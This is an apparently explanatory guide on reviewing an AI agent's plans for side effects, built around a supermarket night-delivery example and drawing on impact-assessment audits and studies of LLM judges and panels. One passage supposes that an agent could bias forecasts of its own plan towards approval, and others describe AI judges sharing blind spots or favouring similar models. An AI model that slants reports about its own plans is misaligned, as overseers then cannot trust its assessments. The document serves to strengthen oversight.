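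It's also hard to forecast who will bear the harm. Suppose residents rate their annoyance from 0 to 10 and the forecast average is 3. Every household might be at 3, or 150 households might be at 9 and the other 450 at 1. Some households have a serious problem only in the second case. To tell the cases apart, the assessor needs to know who sleeps at the front of the house, who works shifts and who can afford thicker windows, and the delivery plan doesn't include this information.

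Trust is harder still, because it depends on history. If the chain promised five years ago that there would never be night deliveries, residents may not believe its new promise to use quiet lorries. Consultation can help, but it can also do damage if people learn that their answers made no difference. In the statements that Singh and colleagues read, assessors most commonly recorded local concerns without following them up, or answered them at meetings that gave people no further chance to influence the project.

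Assessors also consulted business groups in 88% of the sample and community organisations in 51%. Singh and colleagues could not tell whether community groups had been left out, lacked the time and money to take part, or had no stake in some of the projects. New Zealand was the only country where statements specified that local people's input directly shaped the judgment of which impacts were significant. In five of those statements, teams of Māori stakeholders identified the cultural values at risk and assessed the impacts themselves.

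Hinkley Point C, a nuclear power station under construction in south-west England, shows which social forecasts tend to be easier. An audit of the early building work found that the size of the workforce and the share of local workers were close to the forecasts. It was harder to predict where the incoming workers would live. More of them rented privately than expected, and many more settled in the town of Bridgwater. Although more than 90% of workers used the park-and-ride scheme, some left their cars in nearby villages, a problem the developer had not expected.

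### Language models as social forecasters

Interviewing 600 households takes weeks, so people designing a review of an agent's plan will be tempted to ask a language model how the residents would react instead. Researchers have tested two ways of doing this. One is to describe an experiment to the model and ask for the likely result. The other is to have the model answer as each of many different people and add up the answers.

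*Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025) describes research in which GPT-4 predicted the direction and relative strength of effects across a wide range of social science experiments, in many cases more reliably than human experts. Some of the experiments were unpublished, so the model's success probably doesn't come only from results in its training data.

Predictions of the direction and relative strength of effects are useful for comparing versions of a plan. A model might correctly predict that warning the residents reduces complaints more than sending them a voucher does. But it may not be able to predict whether complaints will fall from 200 to 190 or to 20, and reviewers need that number to check the plan against a limit of 30 complaints a month.

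Models have also predicted the results of economic field experiments, which are closer to what an impact review needs because they study people in their ordinary lives. However, the same paper reports blind spots on gender, ethnicity and social norms, which are a serious weakness when forecasting social effects. For example, how night shifts affect the drivers depends partly on who looks after their children, and a model with a blind spot about gender could easily get that wrong.

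The second approach is to simulate a population. The reviewer writes a short description of each household, perhaps using census data, and asks the model to answer as that household. Simulated participants have reproduced some classic findings in economics and psychology but systematically distorted others, according to *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents*. In another project, simulated people reproduced most of the main findings from experiments on the effects of media.

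A large simulated population can look more reliable than it is. Suppose 60% of real households would object to the lorries, but the model tends to make people too agreeable, so only 40% of simulated households object. With 600 simulated households, the usual margin of error is about 4 percentage points, so the reviewer may be confident that the true figure is between 36% and 44%. Simulating 6,000 households would shrink the margin without moving the estimate closer to 60%. Interviewing 30 real households would leave a much wider margin of about 18 points, but a fair sample would give the right figure on average.

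Training on real answers can reduce the bias. Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, collected 2.9 million responses from 400,491 participants in 210 experiments. They trained models on individual responses and tested them on studies left out of the training. Their best model's predictions matched the distribution of human answers 26% better than its base model's and 13% better than GPT-4o's.

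Predicting the whole distribution is the right aim, since it could reveal the 150 very annoyed households that an average conceals. But the 26% improvement measures only how much the training helped, and the final model may still be inaccurate. A fall in error from 0.50 to 0.37 would be a 26% improvement, and so would a fall from 0.10 to 0.074. Kolluri and colleagues suggest using such simulations to decide which hypotheses are worth testing in real experiments. A reviewer could sensibly use a model in a similar way, to help choose which reactions to ask the residents about.

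In 2025, Binz and colleagues made a much stronger claim, that such models can predict and simulate human behaviour in any experiment that can be expressed in language. Critics have challenged the methods behind such claims and dispute what the models are predicting. Even a model that predicted experiments perfectly might be bad at predicting how residents of a real street would react. A participant in a typical survey experiment reads a few paragraphs and answers within minutes, while a resident hears lorries for months and talks to the neighbours about them.

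None of these tests asked a model to review an agent's plan for social or environmental harm, so they are only indirect evidence. The tests of guardrails that use world models are also indirect evidence, because they mostly concern broken rules on a computer. This evidence supports using a model to draft a social forecast, but not treating the draft as a substitute for the people it describes.

### Comparing forecasts with outcomes

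Human assessors have a longer record. Researchers audit an impact statement by checking its forecasts against what happened after the project went ahead. A 1987 audit checked 239 forecasts from 29 American impact statements. Only 30% of the impacts were clearly close to the forecast, and almost as many forecasts counted as accurate mainly because they were vague. It found relatively few inaccurate forecasts and even fewer impacts that nobody had anticipated.

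To avoid vague predictions, Buckley (1991), in *Auditing the precision and accuracy of environmental impact predictions in Australia*, selected only those that contained a number and that monitoring data could test. Their average accuracy was 44%, and according to Canadian Consulting Engineer, a few were wrong by a factor of more than 100. The 44% is an average score for how close the predictions came, not the share that were right, so the magazine was mistaken when it remarked that flipping a coin would have given better results. A simple score of this kind divides the smaller of the predicted and actual figures by the larger. A forecast of 44 complaints when 100 arrive then scores 44%, and so does a forecast of 100 when 44 arrive.

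The assessors' predictions were less accurate when they underestimated harm, and these are the most important errors for a review meant to prevent it. Accuracy averaged 33% for impacts that were worse than expected and 53% for those that were as expected or milder. If the overall figure of 44% is a plain average across both groups, a little under half of the impacts were worse than predicted, so the errors did not nearly all run in one direction.

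The British results look much better. *Auditing the Assessment of the Environmental Impacts of Planning Projects* (Wood, Dipper and Jones, 2000) used site visits, interviews and documents to examine 865 predictions from 28 projects. The researchers could audit 488 predictions and rated 79% of those accurate or nearly accurate. They found only six impacts that nobody had predicted.

Morrison-Saunders (1996), in *EIA auditing to determine environmental management performance*, studied six projects in Western Australia. For part of the study, he started with the 75 impacts that had occurred and looked up what the assessors had written about each. They had predicted 57% accurately and 29% inaccurately, and had not expected the remaining 14%. That is about ten unexpected impacts in six projects, compared with six in the 28 British projects.

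### Why the audits disagree

Assessors in Britain may simply have been better or had easier projects, but part of the difference comes from how researchers count. Suppose the review of the night deliveries made five forecasts:

| Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|
| 120 lorries will pass each night | 118 passed |
| Residents will make 10 complaints a month | They made 40 |
| No lorries will queue outside the store | They queued most nights |
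| Some residents may sleep less well | Some did |
| The air near the depot will not get worse | Nobody measured it |
| (No forecast) | Night workers' cars blocked a side street |

An auditor could score these results in at least four ways, each resembling one of the audits.

| Method | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all forecasts that were clearly close | 1 of 5 | 20% |
| Share of the specific, checkable forecasts that were accurate | 1 of 3 | 33% |
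| Share of actual effects that had an accurate forecast | 2 of 5 | 40% |
| Average closeness of the numerical forecasts | (98% + 25%) / 2 | 62% |

The third method counts the vague forecast about sleep as accurate. The last method gives the highest score here because it leaves out the forecasts about the queue and the parking, along with all others that don't include a number. The methods' scores could fall in a different order with other forecasts, so anyone quoting an accuracy percentage should also name the method.

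Restricting an audit to testable predictions is sound, since nobody can check the rest, but it can make assessors look more accurate than they are. The British auditors could not check 377 of the 865 predictions, mostly because the data were missing, the wording was vague or the timing made a check impossible. The share of all 865 that were accurate or nearly so could therefore be anywhere from 44%, if every unchecked prediction was wrong, to 88%, if every one was right. It is probably somewhere in between, but there is no particular reason to think it matches the 79% found among the predictions that could be checked. Effects that people measure, such as traffic, may well be easier to forecast than effects nobody measures, such as poor sleep.

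Auditors often complain of missing data. Bailey, Hobbs and Saunders (1992), in *Environmental auditing*, found encouraging accuracy in forecasts for artificial waterways in Western Australia, but they could not check many predictions because nobody had collected the monitoring data. Unforeseen effects are also hard to find, because if a developer monitors only the effects in the forecast, auditors will learn of others only if somebody notices them and reports them.

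A percentage also gives every forecast the same weight. Morrison-Saunders points out that assessors can score high by correctly predicting many minor, reversible impacts while missing a major, irreversible one. For example, an assessor who made ten correct forecasts about traffic and missed one death would score 91%.

A forecast can prove inaccurate because the review led people to prevent the impact. One of the Western Australian projects was a mineral processing plant that smelled worse than expected because its pollution control equipment performed badly. When the owners proposed doubling the plant's capacity, the assessment led them to upgrade the equipment, and the smell largely stopped. An auditor who ignored the upgrade would have marked a warning about smells as wrong. Across the six projects, 150 predictions had no matching impact, and in about a third of those cases a related measure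 had prevented the impact. If a forecast of 64 decibels leads the supermarket to deliver at 5 a.m., nobody will find out whether the forecast was right.

Poor forecasts can still be useful if they make people watch for the problem. At a new dam, assessors predicted that lampreys, which migrate upstream to spawn, would get around the wall overland. They didn't, because the wall and its surroundings were unsuitable. But the managers were watching for lampreys, so they smoothed the sharp corners, filled the cracks and put up a mesh to guide them, and the migration worked. According to EIANZ, the professional body for environmental practitioners in Australia and New Zealand, the few audits show that assessors rarely miss an impact entirely but often overestimate or underestimate it.

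### When the forecaster wants the project

Most of these forecasts came from developers or consultants they paid, and in several later audits the errors favoured the project. In *Years late and millions short*, Collard, Dempsey and colleagues (2023) checked the promised benefits of three coal mines in the habitat of endangered caribou in British Columbia. The mines delivered 59% of the forecast jobs and 34% of the forecast corporate tax revenue. The forecast benefits were part of the case for approving the mines despite the harm to the caribou, so officials weighed that harm against greatly overestimated benefits.

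Three mines are a small sample, but the lesson also applies to agents' plans. A reviewer who checks the noise forecast but accepts the forecast saving of £9,000 a week without checking it has examined only half of the trade-off.

Forecasts of water pollution from American mines, by contrast, were too low. *Predicted Versus Actual Water Quality at Hardrock Mine Sites*, by Maest, Kuipers and colleagues, reviewed the impact statements for 70 large mines and compared the predictions with actual water quality at 24. According to Earthworks, the campaign group that published the full report, every mine predicted that it would meet water quality standards, but mining caused violations at 76% of the mines studied in detail.

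The usual cause was failed mitigation. The measures meant to prevent the harm failed at 64% of the mines studied in detail. The full report, *Comparison of Predicted and Actual Water Quality at Hardrock Mines* (Kuipers, Maest and colleagues, 2006), also identifies errors in describing the rock and the movement of water at the site as a cause. Some caution is needed because Earthworks campaigns against damage from mining, although government officials and industry consultants reviewed drafts. The mines studied in detail may also not be typical of all 70.

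The Australian Conservation Foundation's *Emissions blowouts rampant in Australia* reports a similar exercise for greenhouse gases. The foundation's staff went through the statements for hundreds of projects and found eleven facilities that emitted significantly more than estimated. The foundation, too, is a campaign group, and a list of the worst cases can't show how accurate the typical estimate was.

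An AI agent has a goal, so its forecast of its own plan's effects could be biased towards letting the plan go ahead. The audits are a good reason to have somebody else make the forecast, and to compare forecasts with results. Reviewers of an agent that changes delivery times every week can make that comparison far more often than a mining engineer can in a whole career. To make it possible, each forecast needs a number or a clear yes-or-no claim, a place, a date and a margin of error. Reviewers can test a claim such as "at most 40 complaints in the first month", whereas almost no result would disprove "some disturbance may occur".

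The supermarket would have to pay for the sound meters and keep the readings. Bond et al. (2024) argue that a simpler assessment process and more accurate, comprehensive datasets could protect the environment better and give new AI tools better evidence. Without such data, an AI forecaster would have to learn largely from old impact statements, including their mistakes.

### What the statements leave out

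Singh and colleagues examined how assessors in the seven jurisdictions had reached their conclusions, mostly in statements begun between 2012 and 2015. They did not test forecasts against outcomes. The projects varied widely, but assessors in every jurisdiction found few significant impacts. The median was two per statement for the project itself and zero for cumulative impacts.

That could be because developers drop their worst projects before anyone writes a statement, which would be good news. It could also be because the methods make significant impacts hard to find, and much of what Singh and colleagues found supports the second explanation.

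Time limits are one example. Nine of the statements concerned mines that might leak acid into the water. Such leaks can continue for decades or centuries after a mine closes. Eight of the nine covered only the short-term risk, and most stopped at four years after closure or earlier. The assessors may have been right about those years, and an audit four years after closure might have rated their forecasts accurate.

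Their treatment of cumulative impacts was weaker still. Effects from several projects may simply add up, or the combined effect may be larger or smaller than the sum. The 68 statements divided as follows:

| How the statement dealt with combined effects | Share of statements |
|---|---|
| Considered that the total could be larger or smaller than the sum | 4% |
| Considered only simple addition | 15% |
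| Gave a method but did not mention how effects interact | 53% |
| Reported results without explaining the method | 28% |

Adding up the effects of separate night noises may understate their combined harm. A lorry that wakes somebody at 1 a.m. may do little harm if the person soon falls asleep again. But if the bar then closes at 3 and the refuse lorry comes at 5, the same person may get hardly any unbroken sleep, even though three separate assessments could each find only a minor disturbance. None of the statements included extra measures to reduce cumulative impacts, perhaps because a developer can usually control only its own site.

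Assessors were much more confident about mitigation measures for their own projects. In the statements that judged significance both before and after mitigation, 447 significant impacts had a proposed remedy, and the assessors decided that 425 of them (95%) would no longer be significant once the remedy was in place. Yet Singh and colleagues found no statement that assessed both how well the remedies would work and how uncertain that was. Some remedies came with phrases such as "where feasible", which leave it unclear whether anyone will carry them out.

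Carrying out a remedy doesn't guarantee that it works. In Western Australia, developers put 92% of their planned measures into practice, but neighbours could still smell the first mineral plant after its fittings were in place. If the supermarket promises quiet lorries, a reviewer should ask for noise measurements from another street where the chain has used them. Until those are available, it would be safer to judge the plan with ordinary lorries as well.

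Someone has to decide which impacts count as significant. Every statement in the sample relied on professional judgement for most or all of these decisions. Nearly half also used numerical limits for some impacts, but often without giving reasons for those limits, and 69% of the statements did not clearly describe their criteria. Singh and colleagues accept the use of expert judgement but object to leaving out the reasons for it, and they warn that experts who work without a structured method are prone to bias and overconfidence.

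An agent's review could easily have the same problem, because a language model can produce a confident judgement of this kind in seconds. One precaution is to have each reviewer write down the limit, the hours it covers and the reason for it before seeing the forecast. A noise reviewer who has already chosen a limit of 55 decibels between midnight and 4 a.m. can't average over eight hours to get the side streets under it.

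## Divide the review among specialists

A review can give each kind of side effect to a different reviewer, because someone who can choose a sensible noise limit may know nothing about drivers' working hours. Several reviewers are better than one only if they notice different things.

### What makes a reviewer a specialist

A specialist has data, tools, criteria or a record of past cases that the other reviewers lack. Three specialists for the night deliveries might have these:

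| | Noise | Road safety | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | A week of sound readings from the street | Accident records and traffic counts | Rotas and contracts |
| Tools | A sound model | A traffic simulation | A program that adds up hours and rest |
| Criteria | At most 55 dB outside homes, midnight to 4 a.m. | No rise in expected injuries | Shifts of at most nine hours |
| Past cases | Forecasts and readings for ten other streets | Earlier route changes and the accidents that followed | Earlier rota changes and the resignations that followed |

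The record of past cases is the easiest to neglect, but without it a reviewer will repeat its mistakes. If the record shows that the noise reviewer's forecasts for ten other streets were 3 decibels too low on average, the reviewer can add 3 decibels to its next forecast.

A specialist can be a person or an AI system. Two AI reviewers can run on the same language model, as long as one can read the sound meters and the other the rotas.

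Research on software review shows how much the data matter. *CR-Bench* (2026) tested four AI agents on finding bugs in code, and none found any of the memory faults, which usually show up only in records of the program running. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), agents' performance fell by up to 25.5% when they moved from public code to a company's own, where finding a bug more often required specialist knowledge or evidence from a running program.

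Farrag (2026), in *The Elephant-Goldfish Model for software design review*, measured the effect of extra information more directly. He took 47 software design documents and had a language model write a conversation for each, in which a developer and an AI agree on details of the design. The model also planted nine defects in each document. Two reviewers using the same model and instructions then looked for the defects, but only one received the conversation.

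| Planted defect | Found with the conversation | Found with the document alone |
|---|---|---|
| The document omits an agreed decision | 94.8% | 62.4% |
| The document contradicts an agreement | 98.3% | 0.2% |
| The document is wrong or incomplete on its own terms | 87.5% | 88.4% |

The 0.2% is low by design, because Farrag discarded contradictions that a reader could spot without the conversation. He did not filter the omissions this way, so they are more informative. The extra reading also did little or no harm to the search for other defects. However, these scripts stated each agreement clearly and only once, while people in real conversations change their minds.

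If the supermarket once promised residents that it would never deliver at night, even the most skilled reviewer could not discover the broken promise from the new timetable alone.

### One model in several roles

Giving one language model several role prompts takes fewer resources. The model reads the plan once as a noise expert, once as a traffic engineer and once as a union official. All three reviewers have the same knowledge and documents, and only their instructions differ.

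In *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026) tested role prompts on six models, some small by current standards. On a multiple-choice test of knowledge, accuracy fell from 71.6% with no role to 68.0% with a brief expert role and 66.3% with a long one. But a "safety monitor" role raised the share of harmful requests refused on one test from 53.2% to 70.9%. A role may therefore make a reviewer more likely to object without making it better informed.

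A specialist role may also make the reviewer sound better informed. *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026) found that role prompts mainly change the style of an answer, making it sound more expert but harder to read. They were most useful for advice in fields such as medicine and psychology. A manager could easily trust a noise report more because it sounds like an acoustician wrote it.

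Farrag also tested a review tool from Google that passes a document through five stages, with reviewers in different roles. The tool reported 67% of the planted defects and a single plain reviewer reported 75%, leaving out the contradictions, which hardly any reviewer could find without the conversation. The tool took about nine minutes per document and the plain reviewer less than two. The size of the gap in defects reported depended on how he scored the reports, but the tool did not do better under either scoring method. The tool can also supply its reviewers with code, but Farrag gave it only the document, so he tested the roles without specialist data.

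Systems built for one kind of review have mixed results. In *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026), Yang, Yang and colleagues gave AI reviewers 265 real code changes, each with a known security flaw. OpenAI's security tool found 8.3 percentage points fewer flaws than the same model in an ordinary coding tool, mostly because it more often reported nothing, and it cost about five times as much. Anthropic's security system found 7.7 points more than its model alone, at about ten times the cost, and was the only reviewer to find all ten flaws involving operations that run at the same time. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026), two systems built to review research papers found fewer planted errors than a plain prompt, while a third found 12 to 25 points more.

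Dividing a review among specialists can help, but calling reviewers specialists doesn't guarantee a better review. The supermarket chain should compare any panel with a single reviewer that has the same information but no assigned specialty, using old plans whose effects the chain already knows.

Role prompts seem useful for finding questions on which people would disagree. *Knowing When to Escalate* (2026) used the pattern of disagreement among AI agents to pick out hate-speech cases that needed a closer look. This worked better than measuring only how much the agents disagreed, but the advantage disappeared when all five agents had the same prompt. Asking a model to judge the lorries as a resident, a driver and a shopper could similarly show that the plan is contentious, but it won't show how loud the street will be.

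### What each reviewer receives and returns

Every reviewer should receive the exact plan, the baseline, the forecasts with their assumptions, and any relevant promises or agreements. The plan should have a version number so that nobody uses the approval of one timetable for another.

In return, the reviewer fills in a short report. This one uses the noise forecast for the 600 homes, with the other details invented:

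| Item | Noise reviewer's report |
|---|---|
| Plan | Version 3: 120 lorries a night, midnight to 4 a.m. |
| Baseline | The present timetable, with no night deliveries |
| Effect | Noise from passing lorries disturbs sleep |
| Who is affected | People in 200 homes beside the road and 250 in side streets |
| Likelihood of exceeding 55 dB | Almost certain beside the road, about 80% in the side streets |
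| Size | 64 dB beside the road (up 19) and 57 dB in the side streets (up 15); about 1.2 extra awakenings per person per night beside the road |
| Confidence | High for the noise level, which uses readings from this street and ten others; low for awakenings, which assume that everyone sleeps equally lightly |
| Not examined | Unloading at the store, homes near the depot, lorries returning by the same road, drivers' hours |

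Likelihood is separate from confidence, which describes how good the evidence for the estimate is. The 80% likelihood is the chance that the side streets exceed the limit, assuming the forecast is typically off by about 3 decibels. Another reviewer might also estimate 80% but have no readings, and whoever makes the decision needs to know that.

The report also has to explain how the plan causes the harm. In 68% of the cases where Yang and colleagues' reviewers missed a flaw, they had flagged the right file but described a different problem. If a noise report attributes the problem at the loading bay to reversing alarms when the real cause is metal cages, the chain would fix the alarms and still wake people.

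The last row lists what the reviewer didn't examine, because a reader may assume that anything the review doesn't mention, such as the depot, is fine. The row should include only items that are within the scope of the review or plainly connected to the plan, since a list of everything unexamined would be useless.

Short reports are also more likely to be understood. *Investigating communication of findings in Environmental Impact Assessment* (Bond, Retief and colleagues, 2024) describes a study in Joliet, Illinois, in which 70% of 113 residents did no better than blind guessing when asked about the contents of an impact statement. In a follow-up, simulated photographs of the project and simple editing improved understanding.

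### When reviewers miss the same harms

Suppose three reviewers each miss 30% of harms. If their misses are independent, all three miss 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7%, of harms.

Now suppose that 20% of harms are invisible to all three, perhaps because they use the same map and it leaves out a new housing estate. Each reviewer still misses 30% overall, so each misses 10 of the 80 harms in every hundred that are visible, or 12.5% of them. The share that all three miss is:

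$$0.20 + 0.80 \times 0.125^3 \approx 0.202$$

That is 20.2%, more than seven times as many missed harms, although each reviewer tested alone would miss 30% in both cases. Adding a fourth reviewer with the same map would lower the figure only to 20.0%. Adding one with a different map would lower it to 10.2%, even if that reviewer found only half of the hidden harms and nothing else. A mediocre reviewer can therefore be worth adding if it has information that the others lack.

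Language models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, while random choices would match 33% of the time. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered incorrectly picked the same wrong option 87% of the time.

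Researchers often summarise this with the number of independent judges that would provide as much information as the real panel:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

Here n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors, which is 0 if one judge's errors don't help predict another's and 1 if the judges are always wrong together. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had models decide whether one sentence follows from another, and counted the majority view of 100 people as correct. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models choose the better of two answers. In the table, "open-weight" models are those anyone can download, and "frontier" models are leading commercial ones.

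| Panel | Judges | Error correlation | Equivalent independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli: nine models from seven families | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Hossain and colleagues: five open-weight models, two prompts each | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| The same study: GPT, Claude and Grok | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| The same study: six frontier and five open-weight models | 11 | 0.19 | 3.8 |

Agreement among such judges is weaker evidence than it looks. Kohli's nine judges all agreed on 319 of 1,000 items and were wrong on 9% of those. The best single judge matched or beat the panel's majority vote on all three of his main datasets. He chose items on which people disagree to varying degrees, so some of the "errors" may be reasonable minority opinions, but that doesn't make the judges any more independent.

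Choosing models from different companies gives only limited protection against shared errors. Hossain and colleagues found an average error correlation of 0.42 between frontier models from different companies, about the same as the 0.40 among Google's own models. The correlation between a frontier model and an open-weight one was only 0.07. On a set of safety questions, panels that mixed the two kinds gave the best majority vote, with 71.3% correct compared with 68.0% for a panel of GPT, Claude and Grok. On a general test, however, the mixed panel scored 91.5% and the GPT, Claude and Grok panel scored 93.3%, because the open-weight models make more mistakes.

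Voting understates what a panel can find, because it discards a correct answer that only one member gives. On the Colombian law questions, a vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time and the best single model 90.5%, but at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. Reviewers looking for harms can instead pool their findings, which keeps any harm that only one of them found. The gate determines how much weight a lone objection should carry.

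Pooling has limits too. The best of Yang and colleagues' eight models found 78% of the 265 security flaws, and all eight together found 91%, missing 23. If the models' misses had been independent, their individual miss rates would give an expected 0.05 flaws missed by all eight. The four weaker models found only one flaw that the best four had missed.

A reviewer can also have the same blind spots as the agent that wrote the plan. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that models acting as judges give higher scores to models that make similar mistakes, even after allowing for accuracy. One Qwen model judged a smaller Qwen model right 71% of the time and a Llama model right 67% of the time, although the Llama model was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the test. Kim and colleagues attribute part of this effect to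 judges marking a wrong answer as correct when they would have given the same answer themselves.

This matters for internal independent review, in which a fresh instance of the planner's own model criticises the plan. The reviewer hasn't read the planner's reasoning, but if the model tends to overlook people who live beside roads, both will probably overlook them. Both research teams also found that the mistakes of more capable models are more alike, so better models may not solve the problem.

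### Effects that fall between specialists

Reviewers with different knowledge can still miss a harm that none of them was supposed to look for. Suppose the noise reviewer proposes that drivers go slowly past the homes and roll the metal cages over rubber mats. The street becomes quieter, but each delivery takes 75 minutes instead of an hour.

A driver with four deliveries now needs five hours instead of four. The whole shift, including loading and the drive home, grows from 8.5 hours to 9.5, which exceeds the staff reviewer's nine-hour limit. The staff reviewer approved the earlier version and may never see the new one. The last deliveries also finish at 5 a.m., an hour after the end of the period the noise reviewer examined. Both reports were correct when written, but neither describes the plan the chain is about to carry out.

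The simplest protection is to treat every remedy as a new version of the plan. Whoever proposes the remedy lists what it changes, such as delivery times, routes or shift lengths, and the plan goes back to every reviewer whose report depended on any of those. This is more practical than having each pair of specialists meet, because the number of meetings grows from 3 with three reviewers to 28 with eight.

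It also makes sense to check that the agent has adopted the remedy properly. *Precise but Uncoupled* (2026) studied groups of AI agents solving mathematics problems and found that more precise criticism from a reviewer did not guarantee that the solvers would use it.

Some side effects don't fit within any one specialist's area. If night workers park in a side street and block it, the problem is partly about staff and partly about traffic, so each reviewer may leave it to the other. One generalist should therefore read the whole plan and all the reports. Anything that every specialist lists as "not examined" should be assigned to someone. The generalist can be an ordinary language model with no role prompt, which did well enough in Farrag's tests to justify including it on the panel.

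A meeting can lose findings, even though it seems the natural way to look for such effects. Farrag cites experiments from the 1990s in which inspectors of software requirements found more faults when they followed different scenarios than when they used a checklist or no method. Meetings to collect the results could discard valid findings, while pooling separate reports could bring in more false alarms.

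Newer studies of language models have found similar results. *More Is Not More* (2026) reports that simulated people who discuss an issue together drift towards framing it the same way, even when nobody asks them to agree. In *SLMJury* (2026), which used small models to judge answers, no debate did better than its strongest member working alone.

Merging reports has a similar drawback. When Farrag added the Google tool's separate stage reports to its final one, the share of planted defects found rose from 44.9% to 52.0%. Some of that gain may be spurious, since a longer list also matched more of the fake defects he used as a check. Longer lists also take longer to read. Three plain reviews of one document produced about 69 findings, including duplicates.

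These studies mostly tested whether reviewers could find a fault or pick a right answer. They didn't test whether specialists could discover how one specialist's remedy affects another's work, which is the best reason for them to talk. The reviewers could write and submit their reports separately, then discuss only conflicts and side effects of the proposed remedies. The original reports should stay on file so that no objection can disappear unnoticed during the discussion.

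### Who appoints the reviewers

A reviewer hired by the supermarket chain knows that the chain wants its £9,000 a week. If the chain can replace a noise reviewer who objects too often, it may end up with one who rarely objects, even if nobody asks for a false report.

Environmental assessment has the same problem, because the developer often prepares the impact statement. Bond and colleagues note evidence that some statements support the developer's agenda. They describe several arrangements, which differ in what the person deciding on the project reads:

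| System | What the decision-maker reads |
|---|---|
| European Union | The developer's statement |
| United States | A final statement, after a draft and public comments |
| South Africa | A report by an appointed independent practitioner, after public participation |
| Western Australia | A public authority's own assessment, which uses the developer's statement, the public's comments and the authority's other sources |
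| Canada (federal) | A government agency's report, based on the developer's statement and public engagement |

A public body that writes its own report has less reason to favour the project. But if it relies on the developer's measurements, it will repeat any errors in them. The Western Australian arrangement has an advantage here because the authority can bring in information from other sources.

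It is hard to tell how much any of this affects the accuracy of the findings. The British and Western Australian audits of past forecasts measured accuracy in different ways, and neither was designed to compare ways of appointing reviewers, so the case for outside appointment depends mainly on incentives.

A reviewer who is independent of the owner can also make the same errors as the planner. An outside firm that runs the planner's model on the chain's map may miss the same homes. The chain's own sound engineer, taking meter readings on the street, may find those homes but be reluctant to report them. A good panel needs people or systems that are free to object and have their own evidence.

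For the night deliveries, the town council could appoint the noise reviewer and charge the chain a fee. The chain would supply its timetable, and the reviewer could take readings without asking permission. Appointing a reviewer for each small schedule change would be too slow and expensive, so the council could appoint one for a fixed term, such as two years, and pay the same amount whatever the findings. The chain could still choose its own reviewers for effects that fall only on itself, such as fuel costs, because it would bear the consequences of their mistakes.

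## Turn the findings into a decision

The noise reviewer objects to the night deliveries, the traffic reviewer approves of them, and the manager wants the saving. The gate has to weigh these views and decide whether to run the plan, send it back for revision, escalate it to a person, or stop it. The chain should choose the gate's rule before any reports arrive, since a manager who chooses afterwards can pick whichever rule lets the plan through.

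### Four gate rules

Suppose the lorries can take either of two routes. On the main road they disturb the sleep of 450 households. A back lane avoids those homes but passes ten old cottages, and the forecast gives a 2% chance that a year of vibration will make all ten unsafe to live in.

The reviewers score a household sleeping badly for a year as 2 points of harm and a household losing its home as 1,000. The manager rates the year's saving of £468,000 at 1,000 points. All three scores are invented.

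| | Main road | Back lane |
|---|---|---|
| Households at risk | 450 | 10 |
| Harm to each | 2 points | 1,000 points |
| Likelihood | Certain | 2% |
| Expected harm | 450 × 2 = 900 | 10 × 1,000 × 0.02 = 200 |
| Benefit | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Four gate rules, applied to the same forecasts, give four different results:

| Gate rule | Main road | Back lane |
|---|---|---|
| Single veto: any reviewer's objection stops the plan | Stop (noise) | Stop (buildings) |
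| Weighted sum: run if the benefit exceeds the expected harm | Run (+100) | Run (+800) |
| Expected-harm limit: at most 500 points, whatever the benefit | Stop | Run |
| Hard limit, then weighing: at most a 1% chance that anyone loses a home, then the weighted sum | Run | Stop |

**The veto** protects both groups, but it ignores what people lose when a plan is stopped. Drivers who wanted the night pay and road users who wanted lighter traffic get no say. It also gives a lot of power to whoever appoints the reviewers, because the cottages are protected only if somebody is reviewing buildings. Each added reviewer also makes false alarms more likely. If each of eight reviewers wrongly objects to 5% of harmless plans, and their errors are independent, the veto stops 34% of harmless plans.

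**The weighted sum** puts a price on every effect. At £468 a point, it values a household's year of bad sleep at £936 and a home at £468,000. A small increase in the score for bad sleep, from 2 points per household to 2.3, would raise the harm on the main road to 1,035 points and stop the plan. The sum also lets the chain's gain offset the residents' loss, although nobody has to pay the residents anything.

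**The expected-harm limit** doesn't count the benefit, so no profit, however large, can justify exceeding it. But it still adds harms across people. It counts a 2% chance of losing a home as equal to a certain loss of 20 points, though many people who live in a cottage would disagree. As a result, it spares 450 households a mild harm and leaves ten at risk of a severe one.

The combined rule protects the few from the worst outcome. Where to set the hard limit is a value judgement, since a 0.9% chance of losing a home would pass it. Only the weighing protects people whose harm stays below the limit, and here the main road passes the weighing by a narrow margin.

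The combined rule is probably the best of the four for an agent. The chain can say in advance which harms it won't trade for cheaper deliveries, use the sum for ordinary trade-offs, and send close results to a person.

All four rules depend only on a plan's outcomes. If the chain once promised never to deliver at night, residents may feel wronged by night deliveries even if none wakes them. *Understanding a Robot's Guiding Ethical Principles via Automatically Generated Explanations* (2022) gives a moral value to each action in a plan as well as to each resulting fact, so a gate using this method could count the broken promise as bad in itself.

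### Two people in danger

A rule can also leave the hardest choice undecided. In 2014, Alan Winfield and two colleagues built a robot that simulated the consequences of each action before choosing one. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, 2015) describes the experiments. The small robot had to reach a target without falling into a hole, while other robots, standing in for humans, moved towards the same hole. The robot could save a "human" by driving towards it, which made the human turn aside to avoid a collision.

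In its simplest form, the rule was to choose the action with the least bad outcome for the human. Under this rule, unlike under a veto, failing to step in counted as a choice with consequences.

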